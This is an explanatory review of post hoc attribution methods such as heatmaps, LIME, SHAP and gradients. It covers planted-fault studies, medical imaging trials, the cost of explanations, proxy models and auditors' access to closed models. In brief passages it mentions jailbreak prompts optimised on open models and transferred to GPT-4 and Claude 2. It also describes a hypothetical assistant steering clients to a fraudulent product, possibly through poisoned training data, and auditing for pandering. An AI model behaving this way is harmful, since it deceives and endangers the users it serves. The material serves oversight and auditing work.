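Successful discoveries don't show how many faults people missed, which researchers can measure only if they know the faults in advance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays or recognise dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same signal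 to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if none of these signals moved more than 10%.

They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the averages for the tag in the hand X-rays:

| Method | Faulty network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Normal network, tagged image: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Untagged image: similarity between the two networks' maps |
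|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided back-propagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column covers the case where someone already suspects the tag and tests an image that contains it. All four methods highlight the tag, but the second column shows that they also highlight it to a considerable extent in a network that doesn't rely on it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and see whether the network's answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but it doesn't prove that the network has a fault.

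The third column covers someone who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no useful warning in this case. Their numbers clearly support this only for guided back-propagation, since the other methods' maps for the two networks were only weakly similar. But noisy gradient maps can differ for many reasons, and a person checking a real network has no fault-free copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a measure by which some post hoc methods may be effective against unknown faults, though someone still has to recognise the fault in the explanation.

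All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Properties of the whole image are even harder to show on a heatmap. Instead of heatmaps, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* used networks trained to detect sharpness and contrast, and found that these properties distinguished positive from negative X-rays in one public dataset.

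Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With heatmaps from SmoothGrad, the only attribution method in this part of the study, the median was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group had been warned about shortcuts and used a method that measures how much a concept named in advance, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class.

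### Learning to predict a classifier

Finding a fault is one sign of understanding a classifier, and predicting its answers is another. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested the second with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied a few images with the classifier's answers, and some of them also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps. The usefulness of a method is

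utility = accuracy of people who trained with the heatmaps / accuracy of people who trained without them

combined over three rounds of training. The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had got wrong.

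| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

For the huskies, Grad-CAM helped most. By the last round, people who had trained with it predicted 84% of the answers correctly, while those who had trained without heatmaps predicted 63% correctly. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also had a statistically significant effect for the huskies. For the leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced significant gains, and none of the methods helped with the foxes.

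Deletion scores, the usual automated measure of faithfulness, did not predict which methods would help people. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps leave out information people need. A heatmap can show that the classifier used a fox's ears, but not whether their shape, colour or size mattered. They found that explanations were less useful when the highlighted regions looked more similar in the two classes, and the foxes had high similarity for every method. The husky result fits this account, because people can easily recognise snow once a heatmap points to the background.

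*Conversational Explanations* (2025) used a different test, in which people had to choose the most accurate of three classifiers. The classifiers gave the same answers on five images, and only their explanations differed. These came from Grad-CAM, LIME, Integrated Gradients or SHAP. But the researchers had selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations, so people could succeed by choosing the most sensible-looking heatmaps. That strategy may fail on images that weren't selected this way.

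### Plausible heatmaps and wrong diagnoses

Radiologists can mark where a disease is visible, and researchers can compare a heatmap with those marks. Saporta, Gui and colleagues made this comparison for seven methods and ten conditions in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on small findings and those with complex shapes, and did better when the network was more confident. *SHAMSUL* (2023) compared all three families on chest X-rays, using Grad-CAM, LRP, LIME and SHAP. None of the four highlighted anything medically significant for lung lesions.

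These comparisons can't distinguish a bad heatmap from a network that relies on the wrong part of the image. For someone deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, it matters more whether odd-looking heatmaps accompany wrong answers. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the network and site, 47% to 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong.

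They measured how plausible a heatmap was by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

An evenly spread heatmap has an E of 1. With Grad-CAM on the convolutional network, the chance that a correct finding had a higher E than a wrong one was 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The network's own confidence did better at all three sites, with 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. On smaller samples, LIME and SHAP heatmaps were also at or below chance at the training hospital and somewhat better than chance in Hanoi.

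The Hanoi pattern was reversed at the training hospital, where, among findings of similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong. An error detector fitted there learned to treat concentrated heatmaps as a sign of error, which made it perform worse in Hanoi. The Hanoi result is therefore not a clear reason to use heatmaps alongside confidence. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of the reversal came from differences in which diseases the network reported at each hospital.

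The mathematics of Grad-CAM helps to explain why it adds so little. This convolutional network averages each of its final feature maps and computes the class score z_c as a weighted sum of the averages plus a bias b_c. Before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map M, up to a constant factor, therefore satisfies

Σ M(u, v) = H × W × (z_c − b_c)

where the sum runs over all H × W cells. The heatmap spreads out the same evidence that the score adds up. A confident false alarm requires strong evidence, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct finding. The vision transformer has no such averaging step, but its heatmaps were no better at revealing errors.

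E is a coarse measure, so a radiologist might notice a suspicious detail within the chest that E doesn't capture. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test this with readers.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with image explanations. Advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations.

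The explanations therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This is compatible with no benefit, but also with recovering more than half of the loss. Most of the harm remained even though the heatmaps gave reason to distrust the network. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

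Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured clinical decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but that count combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the AI's advice. In one study that the review counts as an improvement, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the heatmaps prompted were wrong.

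The order of the readings can also distort the results. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM and read about 25% faster. They always read the scans without heatmaps first, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the same scans a second time.

Results from everyday practice conflict. The review describes 45 emergency physicians who did not change their diagnoses when they saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work. It also describes a study at three centres that found a significant improvement in diagnosis. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, and two of those found a benefit. Both had changed how clinicians received the advice, one by presenting arguments for and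 against a diagnosis and the other by showing similar past cases.

Most clinicians nevertheless said they liked the explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, which is a benefit only if the advice is good. 27 ophthalmologists were also tested on several kinds of AI output, and they often understood less than they thought.

### Comparing the families

By the review's classification, its studies used gradient methods most often (45 times), followed by methods that alter the input, including LIME and SHAP (23 times), and propagation methods (13 times). The largest direct comparison in the review randomly assigned 118 people, who were not clinicians, to LIME, LRP or counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to give a different answer. The counterfactual images did better than LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction.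 The review does not report that either LIME or LRP did better than the other.

Differences within a family can matter as much as those between families. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the huskies, while the plain gradient, from the same family, helped little there but was among the best for the leaves. Results also depend on the network. On X-rays that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point of Grad-CAM's map fell inside the marked area 57.5% of the time for Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network and 38.1% for their transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

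The evidence doesn't support calling any one family the best at helping people find mistakes. LRP led to the horse discovery, but none of the controlled experiments on planted faults or on predicting a classifier's behaviour included LRP or LIME. Those experiments also used image classifiers, and their results may not apply to language models, where a highlighted word is easier to name than a highlighted patch of fur. Tan and colleagues had annotators judge whether heatmaps gave a clue to the cause of language-model failures, but this doesn't show whether users with heatmaps would catch more wrong answers than users without them.

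## What each level of access makes possible

The choice of method often depends on what the network's owner lets people see. The table below gives the minimum access each method needs and the number of passes it takes, assuming one forward pass yields the output score. The number of features is n.

| Method | Least access needed | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Answers only | One per altered input, until the search ends | 0 |
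| LIME, KernelSHAP | Answers only, though probabilities help | One per mask | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | Answers only, though probabilities help | n + 1 | 0 |
| ContextCite | Output probabilities | One per mask, often 32 or 64 | 0 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | Gradients at the input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients at the input | About 50 | About 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at the input | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
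| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | 1 | Part of 1 |
| Attribution patching | Internal activations and gradients | 2 | 1 |
| Activation patching | Ability to overwrite internal activations | One per component | 0 |
| LRP, guided back-propagation | Ability to alter the backward pass | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | Ability to alter the backward pass | 2 | 1 |

Someone who has the weights can run every method in the table. An interface that returned only gradients at the input would be enough for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but not for AttnLRP, which changes derivatives inside the network. More access doesn't guarantee a better explanation, though. LIME-LLM needs only queries, yet it gave higher ranks than Integrated Gradients did to the words that people had marked.

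### The cost of explaining one prompt

In this example, a language model answers a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each token is a feature, and a forward pass takes 0.1 seconds. A backward pass takes about as long if it computes gradients for the input but not for the weights. A mask token replaces each removed token, so the prompt keeps its length.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
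| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0.2 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 10 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | 1,001 | 0 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Surrogate with 5,000 masked queries | 5,000 | 0 | 8 minutes 20 seconds |

If the features were sentences, the first two rows would stay the same, but leave-one-out would be much faster. With 50 sentences, it would take 51 forward passes, or about 5 seconds, which is half the time of the 50 integration steps. The surrogate could also use far fewer queries, because it would have 50 weights to fit instead of 1,000.

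Counting passes overstates how much time gradient methods save. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, timed several methods on records of AI agents' actions, using a model with 2 billion parameters. Leave-one-out averaged 41 forward passes and 9.6 seconds per question, and ContextCite took 64 passes and 9.9 seconds. Their gradient method took 2.1 seconds, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Leave-one-out took about 14 times as many passes as the gradient method but less than five times as long. A backward pass also needs more memory, because it uses stored activations from the forward pass.

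### Estimating gradients from queries

Without access to gradients, one can estimate a slope by changing one feature by a small step h and measuring how the output responds. This is called a finite difference:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h

Here e_i is a list with a 1 for feature i and 0 for all the others. At (0.3, 0.2), the example network outputs 0.5. Raising x1 to 0.4 raises the output to 0.6, so the estimated slope in x1 is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Estimating the slope in x2 takes one more query, for a total of three. With n features, this method takes n + 1 queries, while back-propagation computes all n slopes in one pass. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so estimating the gradient this way takes 150,529 queries.

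The number grows with n because each query returns only one number. Close to x, the network is approximately linear:

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + g_1·ξ_1 + … + g_n·ξ_n

Each altered input gives one equation for the n unknown slopes g_1 to g_n. Fewer than n equations can determine the slopes only with an extra assumption, such as the Lasso's assumption that most slopes are zero.

Changing all the features at once doesn't get around this. With m copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise ξ_k of standard deviation σ, the estimate is

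ĝ = (1/m) × Σ_k ξ_k × (f(x + ξ_k) − f(x)) / σ²

This is correct on average, by the same argument that made SmoothGrad a regression. But if the network is linear near x, the expected squared error is (n + 1)/m times the squared length of the true gradient. Reducing the typical error to 10% of that length therefore takes about 100 × (n + 1) queries. For 1,000 features that is about 100,000 queries, a hundred times as many as changing one feature at a time. Casper and colleagues similarly write that many query-based methods of searching for a model's weaknesses inefficiently estimate gradients that white-box access would supply exactly.

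The estimated slope also depends on the size of the step. If a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, a step of 0.001 will usually leave the reported output unchanged, so the estimated slope will be zero. A large step can cross a bend in the function. At (2, 1), where the true slope is 0, lowering x1 by 2.5 lowers the output to 0.5 and gives an estimate of 0.2.

Even a perfect estimate of the gradient has the gradient's faults. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that estimated gradients violate Sensitivity, as true gradients do. One could estimate Integrated Gradients instead, but this would take 50,050 queries for 50 steps and 1,000 features.

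Finite differences are usually impossible for language models accessed through an ordinary service, because a user can delete or replace a word but can't change it by 0.01. Query-only explanations of these models therefore measure the effect of removing or replacing text.

### When a service returns only text

Without token probabilities, a user can't detect changes too small to alter the answer. Suppose that removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of the answer "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60. The most likely answer is still "yes", so a single query will probably show no effect. The user can estimate the probability by asking the same question many times, but after 100 answers the estimate of 0.60 still has a standard error of about 0.05. With token probabilities, a single forward pass would give the exact number.

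Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, compared the two situations directly. They adapted LIME to explain one sentence of a model's answer by the sentences of its prompt, in two versions:

- The grey-box version removes sentences from the prompt, as ContextCite does, and computes the log-probability of the original answer sentence.
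- The black-box version has the model write a new answer for each mask. It then scores how similar the new text is to the original sentence, using a measure that matches words by their meaning in context.

In their main test, the prompt was a list of facts about a person and the model had to write a short biography from them. The researchers asked the model to write the biography again, once with only the sentences a method had selected and once with only the others. A separate language model judged how far each new text implied the original sentence. The faithfulness gap is the first score minus the second, so higher is better. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

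| Method | What it uses | Faithfulness gap |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, grey-box | Probabilities | 0.149 |
| LIME, black-box | Text | 0.131 |
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities | 0.123 |
| Trained interpreter | Text | 0.108 |
| Llama's own account of what mattered | Text | 0.066 |
| Random selection | Nothing | −0.244 |

Removing access to the probabilities lowered LIME's score by only 0.018, which is not much compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.011). Using only the output text also avoids an error that log-probabilities can cause. If the model expresses the same fact in other words after a sentence is removed, the log-probability of the original wording drops sharply, which the grey-box version wrongly counts as a loss of content.

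The small difference may not carry over to other tasks. Facts such as the year of an athlete's debut tend to reappear in the biography almost word for word, which makes a change in the text easy to detect. The measure also favours methods that select many sentences. A method that selected all of them would score very well, because the test would compare the complete list of facts with an empty one.

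The difference in computation is much clearer. Scoring a fixed answer takes one forward pass, whereas generating a new answer of 100 tokens takes 100, though each pass after the first can reuse earlier computation. Both versions of LIME used up to 1,000 masks per prompt. Rezaee and colleagues' own method, the trained interpreter in the table, avoids these repeated queries. They collect the model's answers to 20,000 queries, train a small network to recognise which prompts and answers belong together, and use it to train a second network that selects the influential sentences. LIME, at 1,000 masks per prompt, reaches the same number of queries after 20 prompts. But a network trained this way may select sentences that are merely related to the answer, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. They also write that the interpreter beats the models' own accounts.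 By this measure, it does for Llama but not for Gemma-2-9B, whose own account scored 0.289 against the interpreter's 0.228.

### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Another way to handle missing probabilities is to compute them with a different model. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model once to get its answer. It then gives the prompt and this fixed answer to a smaller open model, masks parts of the prompt, and computes how much less probable the answer becomes. The attributions come from a linear surrogate fitted to these changes, with masks weighted by distance as in LIME.

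They tested this on 50 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. GPT-4o mini answered the questions, and an open Qwen model with 8 billion parameters explained the answers. The comparison method, gSMILE, queries GPT-4o mini again for every masked question and compares the texts. Both methods used 60 masks per question. People had marked the five words they considered most influential in each question, and the researchers scored both methods against these words using AUROC, as in the LIME-LLM tests. The open model scored 0.563 and gSMILE scored 0.431.

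Neither result is good, since a random ranking would score 0.5. Direct querying did worse than chance, and reversing its ranking would give 0.569, slightly above the open model's score. More importantly, the test measures only plausibility, so it can't rule out that the method explains Qwen rather than GPT-4o mini.

That objection would matter less if a proxy usually responded to a prompt in the same way as its target. Research on a related question, which training examples influenced a model, is somewhat encouraging. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) changed the training data of small and large models and found that their predictions usually changed together, although this relationship can break down when the proxy is very small. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that proxies of a different size still worked if their architecture resembled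 the target's, but results could be substantially worse when the target's architecture was unknown. Users of a closed model often don't know its architecture, and they can't train the proxy on the same data either.

Attacks on language models provide more indirect evidence. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were made by using gradients to optimise a prompt on an open model and then giving that prompt to the closed one, so different models must share some sensitivities. But an attribution has to be right about the particular prompt being explained, whereas an attack needs to work on only some prompts.

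Direct comparisons of how models use a prompt are less encouraging. The ban on commas influenced Qwen3-4B but had little effect on Qwen3-0.6B, and the maths-expert instruction helped Mistral-7B but harmed GPT-OSS-20B. In both cases, using one model to explain the other would have given a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues used three small open models as proxies to explain actions by GPT-4.1, such as cancelling a flight reservation. For each of 1,041 questions, the proxy had to find the earlier step on which the action was based, such as a rule in the company's policy. The three proxies ranked the correct step first on 38%, 54% and 57% of the questions. They must therefore have often explained the same action differently, and when they did, at most one could be right about what GPT-4.1 used. A system that combined all three and used another language model to settle disagreements found the correct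 step 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large model that read the whole record.

This result is useful for finding the relevant rule in a long record. Liu and colleagues say that this differs from finding what caused the action inside GPT-4.1, because their correct answers come from annotations of the record. To test a causal claim, one can use the proxy to propose a few important sentences, then query the closed model with each one removed. This takes a handful of queries instead of thousands, but it will miss any important sentence that the proxy ranked too low.

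### What outside auditors can see

People who investigate a model for the public face the same limits. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the instructions it gave the assistant and the documents the assistant retrieved. The company that developed the model also has the weights and training data, and can test whether corrupted training examples caused the behaviour. An outside regulator may have only the inputs and outputs, and often has to reason from a surrogate. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, researchers still need ways to quantify the uncertainty of such findings.

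In such a case, if the regulator doesn't have the hidden instructions or the retrieved documents, it can't attribute any part of the output to them, whichever method it uses. Repeating the query later may not help, because the provider can update the model without telling anyone, and the regulator would then be explaining a different model.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are insufficient for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test, so the findings depend on which ones the auditors think of, and a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to users' political views. With only queries, the auditor can collect examples and look for signs of pandering, but access to activations would also let the auditor train a classifier to detect from them whether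 a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

They also argue that black-box explanations are often misleading and that gradients would improve them. The evidence for this is weaker. SHAP, which needs only queries, and Integrated Gradients, which needs gradients, did about equally badly at predicting how networks respond to changes. A query at least measures the model's actual response to a particular change. For local explanations, the main benefits of white-box access are less computation and the ability to examine what happens between the input and the output.

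In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the finished model. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, where the result applies to the car that people will drive. Training data and code give less conclusive evidence, because the same data and code can produce models that behave differently. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, and auditors can reuse them when a developer changes the model's architecture. Cen and Alur agree that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions and that auditors often need more access, such as to log-probabilities. The two papers therefore disagree more about how much access should be normal than about what queries can show.

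Developers have several reasons for withholding internals. If weights leaked, a company could lose its competitive advantage and others could misuse the model. Closer scrutiny might also expose weaknesses or poor risk management, which could damage the company's reputation or make it legally liable. Casper and colleagues think the risk of leaks is manageable, but they expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more. They note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

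As a compromise, they propose letting auditors run analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights. An auditor could send a prompt and a program for computing attributions, and receive only the resulting numbers. In one version, auditors develop their analysis on a mock model they can fully access, and the developer then runs it on the real one. Alternatively, auditors could work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and rules against conflicts of interest, like those in financial auditing, would add legal protection.

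Such an interface can still leak information. In a linear model, the gradient at the input is the list of weights, so anyone who receives the gradient has copied the model. Deep networks are harder to reconstruct, but Casper and colleagues warn that some internal quantities, such as products of weights and activations, may make it possible. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone else decide, and they say that how to design a secure and flexible interface is an open problem. A model's owner can also make explanations misleading, so it matters who controls the analysis.

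The commitments that US companies made in late 2026 leave most questions about auditors' access open. On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) describes it as leaving the policing to the companies themselves. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The audits themselves have no deadline, and none of the dated commitments specifies whether the auditors will get answers, probabilities or weights. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors.

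The US government negotiated its own access separately. In August 2026, leading AI companies accepted a voluntary framework that lets the government review their most advanced models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the terms. Casper and colleagues want every audit to disclose the auditors' access and methods, because readers need this information to interpret the results properly.
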